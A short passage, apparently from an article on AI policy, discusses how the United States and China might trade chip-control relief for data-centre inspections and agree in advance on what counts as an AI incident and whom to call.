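The two countries could therefore trade unequal concessions. The United States might relax some chip controls in exchange for inspections of the data centres that received the chips. Each government would get something it wants, and could end the arrangement if the other cheated. According to AI Frontiers, the political will for a larger agreement will probably come from a shock that frightens both governments at once. It would help if their officials had agreed before then on what counts as an AI incident and whom to call.
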